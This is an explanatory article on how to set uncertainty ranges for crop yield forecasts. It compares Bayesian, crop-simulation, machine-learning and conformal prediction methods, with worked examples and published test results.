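Much of the state-level error in August 2026 cancelled in the national corn forecast, but some of the errors may have shared a cause. Ibendahl's corn model was 14.7 bushels below USDA in North Dakota and 13.7 below in North Carolina but well above it in Tennessee, Texas and Colorado, which left a national gap of only 2.1 bushels. However, the corn and soybean models, which Ibendahl fits separately, were both too high in Nebraska and Tennessee. Ibendahl suspects the history of the ratings, which both models use. A fault in the ratings could affect many states at once.

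Eighteen states form 153 pairs, and 30 seasons is little data for estimating 153 correlations. An easier way to get the national range is to run the whole model for each past season, compare the national hindcast with the national yield, and use the spread of those errors, which already reflects any offsetting of errors between states.

A forecaster who needs the regions to stay separate can use a copula, a function that joins the regions' probability distributions and sets how strongly their yields move together. *Probabilistic Crop Yields Forecasts With Spatio-Temporal Conditional Copula Using Extreme Weather Covariates* (2025) does this for Ontario. It groups similar regions, fits a Bayesian time-series model to one representative of each group and links the leftover errors with a copula that accounts for extreme weather. This suits an insurer with policies in several regions, who needs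 to know how often crops in those regions will fail together.

### Bayesian models and short records

A Bayesian model begins with a prior distribution, which states how plausible each value of the unknown quantities is before the forecaster looks at the data. These quantities might be the trend, the effect of a hot July and the size of the yearly scatter. The data then make some values more plausible and others less, and the result is the posterior distribution:

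$$p(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown quantities and $y$ for the past yields. The posterior describes the trend and the effect of heat, not the next harvest. For the harvest, the forecaster needs the posterior predictive distribution, which averages over every plausible value of $\theta$:

$$p(\tilde y\mid y)=\int p(\tilde y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta$$

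Few forecasters solve this integral by hand. A computer usually approximates it as follows:

1. Draw one set of values from the posterior.
2. Use them, with this season's conditions, to calculate an expected yield.
3. Add a random error of the size those values imply for a single season.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as the 90 percent range.

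Skipping the third step is the same mistake as dropping the 1 from the regression formula.

The Bayesian approach is most useful for a region with a short record. Suppose a district has five recorded seasons averaging 140 bushels per acre, and its yields vary from season to season with a standard deviation of 15. Long-run averages in similar districts center on 160 with a standard deviation of 10. The posterior estimate of the district's long-run average is 146, with 69 percent of the weight on its own record and 31 percent on the similar districts. The 90 percent range for the next harvest is about 120 to 173. After 30 seasons, the district's own record would get 93 percent of the weight.

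A hierarchical model estimates the 160 and the 10 from all the districts together, so the forecaster does not have to supply them. It also estimates each district's own average. That estimate depends mostly on the district's own data if its record is long, and more on data from the other districts if its record is short.

USDA has considered such models for its own forecasts. *A model-based approach to forecasting corn and soybean yields* proposed a Bayesian hierarchical model as an alternative to the judgment of the Agricultural Statistics Board. Cruze described a model that combines weather data with two interview surveys and a survey based on field measurements, and makes the state forecasts agree with the regional one. It produces a measure of uncertainty, which NASS can't calculate for the Board's judgment, and shows how much weight each survey received.

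### A test on 21 years of wheat

Li, Kitsios and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Ensemble Projection of Climate Change and Technological Impacts*, tested one part of the hierarchical idea, whether each country should have its own error size. Using national wheat yields from 1961 to 2018, they modeled the yearly change in the logarithm of yield from the two previous changes, the growing season's temperature and a technology effect that fades with time. They compared a version with the same error variance for every country to one in which each country had its own variance, drawn from a common distribution estimated from all the countries.

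They then checked the 95 percent ranges against 21 years left out of the fitting. For Australia, where droughts make yields erratic, the ranges with a shared variance contained the outcome in 15 of the 21 years (about 71 percent), and those with separate variances did so in 19 (about 90 percent). The shared variance was too small for Australia because it is an average across countries.

For world production, the shared-variance ranges contained all 21 outcomes, which Li, Kitsios and colleagues took as a sign that the ranges were too wide. They may be right, but the evidence is weak, because perfectly calibrated 95 percent ranges would contain all 21 outcomes about one time in three. The Australian result is much harder to explain by chance.

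Most of the Australian yields that fell outside the hierarchical ranges over the whole record came in the drought years 1967, 1982, 2003 and 2007. Li, Kitsios and colleagues regard this as desirable, because a few outcomes should fall outside a 95 percent range and these were the extreme ones. A grain buyer might disagree, because a warning would have been most useful in those years.

The test was also easier than forecasting a harvest because the model uses the temperature of the whole growing season, which nobody knows in advance. The model assumes that errors in different countries are independent, although a single drought can affect several countries. It covers 40 of 57 wheat-growing countries. Li, Kitsios and colleagues started with the 15 largest producers and added another country only if doing so raised the model's evidence, the probability density that the model assigns to the data.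 That rule tends to favor countries with steady yields, so the good results may not carry over to small producers with erratic yields, which are often the countries that aid agencies worry about.

### Crop simulation with old weather

A crop simulation calculates a plant's growth day by day from sunlight, temperature and water. The Nebraska-led group uses one called Hybrid-Maize for its 43 locations. According to CropWatch, local agronomists supply the planting date, plant density and corn variety for each site, and the simulation also uses the two or three most common soils.

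To make a forecast on 4 August, for example, the group runs the model with measured weather up to that day. It then simulates the rest of the season 20 or more times, each time with the weather from a different past year. The range is the spread of the final yields. In June nearly all the weather comes from past years, so the range is almost as wide as the site's usual variation in yield. By September most of the weather has been measured, so the range is narrower.

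Grassini, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Corn Yield Forecasts as of July 14*, published the first of that summer's forecasts, and the same team followed it with *2026 Corn Yield Forecasts as of Aug. 4* and *2026 Corn Yield Forecasts as of Aug. 25*. The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so even a perfect one should miss half the time. These are five of the unirrigated sites, in bushels per acre:

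| Site | Long-term average | 14 July | 4 August | 25 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay Center, Nebraska | 189 | 172 to 229 | 178 to 228 | 210 to 217 |
| Ames, Iowa | 249 | 239 to 265 | 240 to 262 | 239 to 248 |
| Beatrice, Nebraska | 183 | 121 to 169 | 141 to 157 | 151 to 151 |
| Olney, Illinois | 211 | 195 to 218 | 195 to 203 | 190 (mature) |
| McCook, Nebraska | 118 | 54 to 92 | 43 to 51 | 36 (mature) |

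Supporters of model-based ranges want the width to reflect how uncertain the yield is at each location. In July the range was 57 bushels wide at Clay Center and 26 at Ames, because Clay Center's crop depended more on rain that had not yet fallen. A fixed percentage of the forecast would have given Ames the wider range.

The simulated crop had matured by 25 August at nine of the sites with a published final yield, counting irrigated and unirrigated corn separately. Seven finished below their 4 August range and two exactly at its lower end. The chance of all nine finishing in the bottom quarter would be about one in 260,000 if the sites were independent, but much of the region had the same warm nights, which shorten the time corn has to fill its grain. Heat also makes corn mature sooner, so the sites that finished first were more likely to have lost yield to it.

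Even so, the method treats every past year's weather as equally likely to follow, which may be a weakness here because nights had been warmer than normal across the Corn Belt since mid-May. If warm spells tend to last, the forecaster should give more weight to past years with warm Augusts.

All of these misses are differences between one simulation and another, so they don't include error in the crop model itself, and neither do the ranges. At Beatrice, the range had shrunk to a single number by 25 August, before the simulated corn was mature, although nobody knows the area's yield to the nearest bushel in August. Sites where the corn is mature get one figure with no range.

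Morell and colleagues (2016), in *Can crop simulation models be used to predict local to regional maize yields*, give an idea of how large the missing error is. They simulated corn yields for 45 locations from 2011 to 2014 using the actual weather, and compared the results with reported yields. After they adjusted the simulated yields using long-term averages, the county-level RMSE was up to 18 percent. The agreement improved over larger areas.

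Adding an error of that size makes the range much wider. At Clay Center on 25 August, the published range of 210 to 217 implies a standard deviation of about 5 bushels from the weather, while 18 percent of the yield is about 38 bushels. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(5² + 38²), or about 38 or 39 bushels, and the range that should hold half the outcomes becomes roughly 187 to 240. Since 18 percent is an upper figure, this range may be too wide, but half as much model error would still give about 200 to 227.

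Some of the missing error also tends to make the forecasts too high. Hybrid-Maize simulates well-managed fields without pests, disease, hail, flooding or nutrient shortages, and most of these can only lower the yield. Grassini and colleagues warn that yields in affected fields will be lower than the forecasts. The warning helps a farmer who knows the field, but a trader would have to guess how many bushels to subtract.

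### When the assumptions set the width

Critics of these models say that when data are scarce, the range mostly reflects the forecaster's assumptions. The wheat model shows how easily this can happen. For the version with a shared error variance, Li, Kitsios and colleagues used a common prior that they describe as non-informative, an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters 2 and 1. With 40 countries and decades of data, this prior makes almost no difference. But if a forecaster used it for one country with five years of data, in which yields varied by about 15 percent a year, the posterior estimate of that variation would be about 55 percent. The 90 percent range would then run from about 40 to 250 percent of the expected yield, when it should run from roughly 78 to 128 percent.

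The form of the model also matters. Besides the two versions in their main test, Li, Kitsios and colleagues tried one that let every parameter vary by country and one that gave each country its own trend and error variance without any sharing. For the same 40 countries, the logarithm of the evidence was 1,408 with separate but related variances, 1,189 with a single shared variance, 180 without sharing and 143 with every parameter varying. These differences are enormous even though all four models look reasonable on paper, and a forecaster who tried only one model would not have discovered them.

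Past-error tables have the same problem, since using 45 years of errors instead of 20 widened the August corn range from 6.5 to 10.5 percent either side. But anyone can see and redo that choice, whereas few readers of a forecast will look up a prior. A forecaster can deal with much of this by rerunning the model with two or three other defensible priors and publishing the results. In the example district with five seasons of data, cutting the assumed spread among similar districts from 10 bushels to 5 raises the low end of the range from about 120 to 127. With 30 seasons, the low end moves by only about 3 bushels. An insurer whose payments begin at 125 can't determine from the five-season range how much money to set aside, and should know that before relying on it.

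## The case for ranges learned by machine-learning models

Forecasters who write down a regression or a prior decide in advance how the width of the range can change. A textbook regression range, for example, hardly widens in a drought. With machine learning, forecasters can estimate most of this variation from past records. If those records show that yields differ more from expected yields in unirrigated counties than in irrigated ones, or after a hot July, the model can widen the range in those places and seasons.

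Learning a range from data takes many records, which county data can supply. National data for the United States provide only 30 corn yields in 30 years. In *A Phenology-guided Bayesian-CNN (PB-CNN) framework*, Zhang and Diao (2023) used soybean yields from 958 Corn Belt counties over 11 seasons, or up to about 10,500 records. Each record included satellite measures of greenness and data on heat, water and soil.

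County ranges also help users who need more than a national percentage. A grain elevator buys from a few counties, and an insurer's losses depend on which counties fail. Companies already sell such ranges. *See the Yield County by County* (Rapaka, 2026) describes a forecast from the company Intelinair that gives every county an 80 percent range for corn and soybeans and is updated twice a month. The claim that these ranges are calibrated is the company's own.

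### Predicting the ends of the range directly

Quantile regression trains a model to predict the ends of the range instead of the middle. For an 80 percent range, the ends are the 10th and 90th percentiles of yield under the given conditions. Ordinary training minimizes squared error, which pulls predictions towards the average. Quantile regression minimizes the pinball loss:

$$L_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

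Here $y$ is the recorded yield, $q$ is the predicted end of the range and $\tau$ is the percentile as a fraction. With $\tau$ at 0.1, a yield 20 bushels above the low end adds 2 to the loss, and a yield 20 bushels below it adds 18. Raising the low end by a bushel subtracts 0.1 from the loss for every yield above it and adds 0.9 for every yield below it, so the loss is smallest when about one yield in ten is below the low end.

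Suppose eleven counties with the same conditions had yields of 120, 140, 150, 155, 160, 165, 170, 175, 180, 185 and 200 bushels per acre. Here are the total losses for three possible low ends:

| Low end | Loss from yields above | Loss from yields below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 140 | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| 150 | 19 | 36 | 55 |

The best low end is 140. The same calculation with $\tau$ at 0.9 gives a high end of 185. The range extends 25 bushels below the median and 20 above it, and calculating it doesn't require assuming that yields follow a bell curve. In real data no two counties have identical conditions, so the model learns each end as a function of the conditions.

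Quantile regression captures how yields scatter around what the inputs can explain, even when that scatter is lopsided. It doesn't capture the uncertainty in its estimates of the range's two ends. If the county with the second-lowest yield in the example had yielded 130, that one change would have lowered the low end by ten bushels. The loss also does nothing to widen the range when this season's conditions are unlike any in the training data.

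### Forests that keep every past yield

A quantile regression forest reaches the same percentiles by looking up similar cases:

1. Draw a random sample of past county records and grow a decision tree. The tree splits the records repeatedly, for example by whether July rain was below 60 millimeters, until each final group (a "leaf") holds a few records with similar yields.
2. Grow several hundred such trees from different samples.
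3. Find the leaf in each tree that matches the new county's conditions.
4. Weight every past record by how often it shares a leaf with the new county, and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the weighted yields as the 90 percent range.

An ordinary random forest keeps only the average yield of each leaf. Keeping all the yields lets the range widen or narrow with conditions. But the range can never extend below the lowest yield in the training records, so it may understate the losses possible in a record drought.

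Researchers have used these forests for crop yields since at least 2019. *Crop yield probability density forecasting via quantile random forest* (2019) applied one to groundnut and millet yields in Ghana and evaluated its ranges by their coverage and width. Vishwakarma, Zhang and Lyubchich (2025) used forests and linear quantile regression to study wheat yield shocks.

One of the more demanding tests comes from forestry. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Neural Processes Maintain Calibrated Biomass Estimates Across Spatiotemporal Gaps and Disturbance*, predicted the weight of vegetation in parts of Colombia, Peru and Australia. They trained on satellite laser measurements from 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023, and tested on 2021 in areas that they had also kept out of training. They compared a quantile forest, boosted trees with the pinball loss, and a neural process, which is a network trained to predict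 a mean and a variance from whatever observations lie nearby. These are the percentages of outcomes that fell inside the ranges, from the lowest to the highest of the three regions:

| Method | 68 percent ranges | 95 percent ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile forest | 68.5 to 74.9 | 89.8 to 92.8 |
| Boosted trees, pinball loss | 63.8 to 70.6 | 88.1 to 92.9 |
| Neural process | 70.5 to 80.0 | 92.9 to 95.6 |

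The forest's 68 percent ranges were wide enough, but in the worst region its 95 percent ranges missed about twice as often as they should have. The 95 percent ranges extend two standard deviations either side, which is right only if errors follow a bell curve, and large errors were evidently more common than a bell curve allows. The results are respectable for a year withheld from training, but the models were trained on the years on both sides of 2021, and a forecaster would not have data from the later year.

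### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that predicts a county's yield from past records in proportion to how similar their conditions were. The forecaster chooses a kernel, a function that gives the correlation between yields under any two sets of conditions. If $K$ holds the covariances among the past records, $\mathbf{k}_*$ those between the new case and each record, $k_{**}$ the variance before any data and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single season's noise, the forecast and its variance are

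$$\mu_*=\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},\qquad v_*=k_{**}-\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*+\sigma^2$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ lists the past yields as differences from the average, and $\mu_*$ is the forecast difference. The subtracted term in the second formula is what the records have taught the model. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 bushels before any data and the seasonal noise is 9. With no records, the 90 percent range is 36 bushels either side. A single past record with a correlation of 0.9 narrows it to 24. A record with a correlation of 0.1 leaves it at 36.

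A Gaussian process gives a wider range when the new conditions are unlike anything in the data, which neither quantile regression nor a forest guarantees. However, the basic version assumes that seasonal noise is equally large everywhere, and the modeller must choose the kernel, much like a prior. If the kernel leaves out the year, the model also treats 900 counties in one season as 900 independent observations of the weather.

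In 2017, Jiaxuan You and colleagues used a deep Gaussian process to forecast US county soybean yields. They turned satellite images into histograms of pixel values, trained a neural network on them, and added a Gaussian process over location and year to account for errors that nearby counties shared. Their main aim was a better point forecast. *Knowledge-guided machine learning for county-level corn yield prediction under drought* (2025) cites that work among studies that showed deep learning's potential for yield prediction.

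### Networks that predict their own error

A neural network normally outputs one number. To get a range, a forecaster can give it a second output for the variance and train both with the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, which for one record is

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log\sigma^2$$

If the forecast is off by 10 bushels, this loss is 3.6 when the network gives a standard deviation of 5, 2.8 when it gives 10, and 3.1 when it gives 20. Training therefore favors standard deviations that match the size of the error, and the network learns which inputs tend to come with large errors.

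A single network that predicts a mean and a variance captures the scatter in yields, but not the uncertainty in its own predictions. A deep ensemble estimates that uncertainty too, by training several copies of the network from different random starting points. The variance of the combined forecast is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. If four networks forecast 172, 176, 180 and 184 bushels, each with a standard deviation of 12, the combined forecast is 178 with a standard deviation of 12.8, and the 90 percent range is 157 to 199. The ensemble still misses any error that all the copies share because they were trained on the same seasons.

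Pallotta, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Number of Harvest-ready Fruits of Sweet Peppers*, tested a four-network ensemble on a season not used to train it. They followed 691 greenhouse plants over two seasons and predicted how many ripe fruits each plant would carry at a later visit. They then grouped the forecasts by predicted variance and measured the average gap between that variance and the actual squared error. The gap was 0.39 for networks trained on 2022 and tested on 2023, and 0.89 when the seasons were swapped.

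The mean squared errors in their accuracy tests were about 1.65 in 2023 and 0.72 in 2022, so the first gap is about a quarter of the error and the second is larger than the entire error. Pallotta and colleagues call the networks trained on 2023 over-confident in one passage and under-confident in another. If the errors in the two tests were similar, at least some of the stated variances must have been too large, because variances that were all too small could not differ from the squared error by more than the squared error itself. A plausible reason is that fruit counts were harder to predict in 2023, and the networks applied that season's uncertainty to an easier one. With only one training season, they could not learn that it was unusual.

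### Dropout and weight averaging

A fully Bayesian network would have a probability distribution for each of its weights, which may number in the millions. Forecasters use approximations that need less computation. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, they switch off a random share of the network's units each time they run it, so repeated runs on the same county give slightly different forecasts.

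Zhang and Diao combined dropout with the two-output network. Their total uncertainty is

$$\sigma_{total}=\sqrt{\sigma_{model}^2+\sigma_{data}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{model}$ is the standard deviation of the predicted means across runs and $\sigma_{data}$ is the average of the predicted standard deviations. Data uncertainty dominated in their results. That is what one would expect if rain and heat affect fields in ways that county averages can't show, but it also means that most of the width depends on a single learned output. In a later worked example, *Phenology-Guided Deep Learning with Uncertainty Quantification for Soybean Yield Prediction*, Zhang and Diao caution that such estimates need further calibration.

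Some forecasters leave out the data term and use only the spread of the repeated runs. *Smart sensing-enabled risk-aware nitrogen prescriptions via conformal profit bounds for precision agriculture* did this for its comparison methods, taking percentiles from ten separately trained tree models and from 50 dropout runs. In the four-network example above, the spread of the means alone would give a 90 percent range of 171 to 185, a third of the proper width.

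*Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling* (2026) tested an ensemble of five ordinary networks on rainfall. The ensemble set levels that rain should exceed 5, 1 and 0.1 percent of the time, but rain exceeded each one about 25 percent of the time. The levels were too low because the method estimated uncertainty from disagreement among the networks, and the five agreed closely. Networks trained with the pinball loss came much closer to the targets, at 4.3, 1.7 and 0.5 percent.

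Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) is another approximation. After normal training, the forecaster keeps training the network at a higher learning rate, so that the weights move among settings that match the data about equally well, and fits a normal distribution to those weights. Sampling from that distribution gives many versions of the network for little more computation than training one.

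In *Uncertainty-aware neural emulation reveals climate-resilient maize traits at scale*, Saadati, Panelo and colleagues (2026) used SWAG in an emulator, a fast network that imitates the crop simulator APSIM. They trained it on 1.8 million simulations and tested it on others it had not seen. The 95 percent ranges covered 95.67 percent of the simulator's values overall, and between 92.5 and 98.1 percent for each of the 13 outputs. The ranges averaged about 0.8 normalized units wide, which for grain weight is roughly 32 bushels per acre if the outputs are in APSIM's usual grams per square meter. The stated uncertainty also tended to be larger where the errors were larger (a correlation of 0.47).

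This excellent calibration is for simulated yields, not real harvests. Given the same inputs, APSIM always produces the same yield, so the emulator's ranges need to cover only its errors in imitating APSIM. Two real counties with identical recorded conditions can differ by 20 bushels because of hail, pests or a late planting. Ranges for real harvests would also have to cover APSIM's own errors, which can be large, as the Nebraska forecasts suggest. The test simulations also came from the same process as the training simulations, so the emulator wasn't tested on a new kind of season.

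### Models trained before they see any crops

Many countries have far too few records to train a network from scratch, but they could use a pretrained tabular model such as TabPFN. It was trained on millions of artificial data sets, so given a small table of past cases, it outputs a predictive distribution for a new case without further training. In effect, a very broad prior built into the artificial data replaces the forecaster's own.

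Sabo, Meroni and colleagues (2025), in *From Rows to Yields*, tested TabPFN on South African summer crops, using 23 years of yields from five to eight provinces. They withheld each year in turn and used only data available by early April, about three quarters of the way through the season. TabPFN's typical error for maize was 8.9 percent of the average yield, against 7.4 percent for the best conventional model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing that conventional model took 14 days on a computing cluster, while TabPFN took about six minutes. The time saved is a strong argument for using TabPFN in a ministry with one analyst and a laptop.

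The ranges performed worse in 2024, when TabPFN's maize forecast for North West province was about 50 percent above South Africa's official estimates, all of which fell outside the forecast's 95 percent range. Even perfectly calibrated ranges for eight provinces would miss at least once in about a third of seasons if the provinces were independent, so one miss proves little. It is more worrying that this miss occurred because greenness and the other inputs were close to average in the province while the official yield was well below average. The soybean ranges contained the official figures, partly because they were wider than the maize ranges.

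### Thousands of counties, a few seasons

The main objection to all these methods is that counties have similar weather in any given season. Ten thousand county records from ten seasons therefore contain much less information about how seasons differ than about how counties differ.

Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting*, tested models on CY-Bench, a public data set with more than 12,000 regions in 63 combinations of country and crop. They forecast the last five years one at a time, each from earlier years only. TabICL, a pretrained model, was among the best for maize, but it predicted differences between regions much better than differences between years. Its median correlation with actual yields was 0.73 across regions within a year and 0.33 across years within a region.

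Kallenberg and colleagues tested only point forecasts, but their result limits how narrow a range can justifiably be. A forecast with a correlation of $r$ leaves at least $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the original standard deviation unexplained. In the typical country the correlation was 0.33, which leaves 94 percent, so the satellite and weather data justify a range only about 6 percent narrower than one around each region's average yield. In the best quarter of countries the correlation was at least 0.61, enough to narrow the range by about a fifth. These figures use data from the whole season, and a forecast made in July should do worse.

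A test that mixes years can make a model's ranges look more reliable than they will be in a new season. Suppose each county's forecast error is the sum of a local error, with a standard deviation of 12 bushels, and an error shared by all counties that season, with a standard deviation of 8. If the forecaster withholds random counties from every season, the model can learn each season's shared error from the other counties. The test then measures only the local error, which gives a 90 percent range of about 20 bushels either side of the forecast. In new seasons, that range would hold about 83 percent of county yields on average. In a bad season, with a shared error of 16 bushels, it would hold about 62 percent, and most of the misses would be in the same direction.

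Shared errors of this kind show up in real results. Zhang and Diao's county predictions had an RMSE of 4.6 bushels per acre and an average bias of 2.1 over five test seasons. If the errors in 958 counties were independent, they would nearly cancel, and the average error in a season would be about 0.15. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-scale Framework for County-Level Crop Yield Prediction Across Large Regions* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports shifts between years across 630 corn counties that the input data could not explain.

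Defenders reply that one season contains many kinds of weather. Kansas can be in drought while Ohio is too wet, so a model may learn about drought in one place and apply it in another. This is partly true, but a model's errors can be much larger in a region it wasn't trained on. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction*, Chakravarty (2026) trained two kinds of neural network on data from 2017 to 2021 and predicted 2022 yields for over 1,200 US counties. For corn, the better network's RMSE was 22.7 bushels when it was trained and tested in the Heartland region, and 56.2 when it was trained in the Heartland and tested in the Prairie Gateway, in the southern Plains. If the errors were normally distributed, a 90 percent range based on the Heartland errors would have held only about half of the Prairie Gateway yields.

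A better reply is to test the models on whole years withheld from training. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026) did this for US counties from 2017 to 2024. For corn, boosted trees using ordinary satellite data explained 80 percent of the variation in yields when the test withheld combinations of state and year, and 74 percent when it withheld full years. With inputs from AlphaEarth, a model pretrained on satellite images, the figure fell only from 78 to 77 percent. This is encouraging, but much of the variation is between counties, which is easier to predict than variation between years, and eight seasons include few disasters.

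Defenders can also try to estimate the shared error. Sun and colleagues trained models on one year, tested them on others, and used the differences to adjust old records before applying them to a new season. This can remove known differences between past years, but it can't account for unexpected differences in the coming year. To cover those, a forecaster has to widen the range using errors from years withheld from training, as conformal methods do.

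A learned range should at least perform better than a fixed one. The corn yield project at CARD, an agricultural research center at Iowa State University, reported that about 80 percent of the county forecasts from a 2018 network fell within 20 bushels of the actual yield. A fixed range of plus or minus 20 bushels around each forecast would therefore have contained the actual yield about 80 percent of the time. In *A Horse Race Comparison of County-Level Crop Yield Prediction Methods*, Li and Tsiboe tested simple and complex models on the 2015 to 2024 seasons and questioned how much the complex ones add. A buyer of county ranges should therefore ask for their coverage and average width in each withheld season, along with the same figures for a fixed range around a recent county average.

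## The case for correcting any model's range with its past errors

Regressions, crop simulations and neural networks can all give ranges that are far too narrow, for different reasons. Conformal prediction lets a forecaster correct a range without knowing why it is too narrow. The forecaster runs the model on past seasons left out of the fitting, ranks the errors by size and uses one of the largest to set the width of the range. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, credit conformal prediction to Vladimir Vovk and colleagues (2005) and show that it works with essentially any regression method.

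### From ranked errors to a range

The simplest version is split conformal prediction:

1. Divide the past seasons into two groups, and fit the model to the first group only.
2. Predict each season in the second group and record the size of the error, ignoring its sign.
3. Rank these $n$ errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a nominal level of $1-\alpha$, multiply $1-\alpha$ by $n+1$, round up to a whole number $k$, and take the $k$-th smallest error.
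5. Add that error to the new forecast for the high end of the range, and subtract it for the low end.

The errors have to come from seasons that were not used to fit the model. A flexible model can fit 20 past yields almost exactly and still miss the next one by 15 bushels.

Suppose a model made these 20 errors on held-out seasons, in bushels per acre:

0.3, 0.6, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3, 3.6, 4.0, 4.4, 4.9, 5.3, 5.8, 6.5, 7.2, 8.4, 10.1, 16.5

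For a 90 percent range, 0.90 × 21 is 18.9, which rounds up to 19. The 19th smallest error is 10.1, so a forecast of 180 gets a range of 169.9 to 190.1. For a 95 percent range, 0.95 × 21 is 19.95, which rounds up to 20. The 20th smallest error is also the largest, 16.5, so the range is 163.5 to 196.5.

The guarantee comes from ranking the errors by size. The coming season's error, still unknown, and the 20 past ones make 21 in total. If the coming error is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, it has a 19 in 21 chance (90.5 percent) of being among the 19 smallest, in which case the yield falls inside the range. The model doesn't have to be good and its errors don't have to follow a bell curve, but a poor model has large errors and so gets a wide range.

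Lei and colleagues proved that, with $n$ past errors, coverage is at least the nominal level and, if no two errors tie, exceeds it by at most $1/(n+1)$. This guarantee holds on average over all the records that chance might have produced, so the range from one set of 20 errors may hold somewhat more or less than 90 percent of outcomes.

### Records too short for a range

With eight held-out seasons, the coming error has one chance in nine of being larger than all of them. Even a range that reaches the worst past error therefore has only an 89 percent guarantee, and the formula gives an infinite 90 percent range. The minimum depends on the nominal level:

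| Nominal level | Fewest held-out seasons | Error to use with 20 held-out seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 17th smallest |
| 90% | 9 | 19th smallest |
| 95% | 19 | largest |
| 99% | 99 | none is large enough |

The errors must come from seasons that were not used to fit the model. If a ministry has 15 years of yields and uses half for fitting, it has only seven or eight errors to rank, which is too few for a 90 percent range. With 30 years and the same split, it would have 15 errors, enough for a 90 percent range but not a 95 percent one.

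A forecaster who suspects that yields fall further below the forecast in bad seasons than they rise above it in good ones can keep the signs of the past errors and set each end of the range separately. A 90 percent range with a 5 percent chance of a miss at each end then needs 19 held-out seasons instead of nine. But a ministry planning for a poor harvest may only want a low end that the yield has a 90 percent chance of exceeding, and nine seasons are enough for that.

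### The same errors under a bell curve

USDA's error tables also set the range from past errors, but they appear to assume a bell-shaped distribution, whereas the conformal method uses only the order of the errors. The 20 errors above have an RMSE of 6.0 bushels. Multiplying that by 1.73, as USDA does, gives 10.3 bushels either side, almost the same as the conformal 10.1. The two methods differ more at 95 percent, where the Student's t multiplier of 2.09 gives 12.4 bushels either side and the conformal method gives 16.5. One season in the list was much worse than the rest, and under a bell curve such seasons would be rarer than this record suggests.

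Bad seasons also affect the two methods differently. If the worst error had been 30 bushels, USDA's calculation would have widened the 90 percent range to about 14 bushels either side. The conformal range would have stayed at 10.1, because the 19th error would have been the same. But a conformal range from a short record depends heavily on one or two seasons. If a season with an error of 14 replaced the best season in the list, the conformal figure would jump to 14, while USDA's would rise only to 11.6.

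*Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for models that search for formulas to fit data, describes much the same trade-off. Ranges that assume a bell curve work with any amount of data and tend to be narrower, sometimes misleadingly so. Conformal ranges can become very wide with few samples.

Readers can try the method on USDA's August forecasts of corn production. With 20 years of errors, the largest error sets the 95 percent conformal range. USDA's table lists that error as 1,192 million bushels, so the August 2025 forecast of 16,742 million bushels gets a range of 15,550 to 17,934 million, which contained the final figure. The 90 percent range would need the second-largest error, which readers would have to look up in old reports.

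Researchers usually rank errors from hindcasts, which, unlike USDA's record, leave out mistakes in the published reports.

### Letting the width vary

Adding a fixed error to every forecast gives every season's range the same width, as USDA's tables do in percentage terms. Lei and colleagues describe scaling each error before ranking it, which lets the width vary. If a model produces a standard deviation with each forecast, the forecaster can divide each held-out error by the standard deviation for that forecast. If the 19th smallest of 20 such ratios is 2.4, the 90 percent range extends 2.4 standard deviations either side of the forecast, where a bell curve would give 1.645. A season with a standard deviation of 5 bushels then gets a range of 12 bushels either side, and a season with 10 gets 24. This method suits a Bayesian model or an ensemble whose standard deviations are larger in more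 uncertain seasons but too small in all of them.

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from a model that predicts the two ends of the range directly. For each held-out season with yield $y_i$ and predicted ends $L_i$ and $U_i$, the score is

$$E_i=\max\{L_i-y_i,\;y_i-U_i\}$$

The score is positive when the yield fell outside the range and negative when it fell inside. The forecaster ranks the scores, takes the $k$-th smallest as before, and moves both ends of the range outward by that amount. If the chosen score is 6 bushels, a range of 150 to 185 becomes 144 to 191, and a range of 170 to 185 becomes 164 to 191. A negative score moves the ends inward, so the method can also correct ranges that are too wide.

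Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, tested this method against a closely related one and found that it usually gave narrower ranges. Scariolo (2026), in *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical–Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support*, compared the same method with a constant-width conformal range on three years of hourly soil moisture readings from a field in southern Italy, keeping the last 15 percent of the record for testing only. For forecasts a day ahead, the varying-width ranges were better calibrated and 11 percent narrower, because they narrowed in dry conditions and widened in wet ones. However, Scariolo had 3,713 readings for setting the correction, but a yield forecaster may have only 20.

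### Saving scarce years

Dinh and Aires point out in *Nested leave-two-out cross-validation for the optimal crop yield model selection* that crop data sets typically have one sample per year. Splitting such a short record between fitting the model and measuring its errors leaves a poorly fitted model, too few errors to rank, or both.

A leave-one-year-out test avoids the split. With 20 seasons, the forecaster fits the model 20 times, leaving out a different season each time, and gets 20 held-out errors. The older method, the jackknife, adds the chosen error to the full model's forecast and subtracts it to get the range. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) showed in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* that this range has no general coverage guarantee. Coverage can be extremely poor for ordinary regression when there are nearly as many inputs as observations. A yield model with 15 weather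 variables and 20 seasons is close to that.

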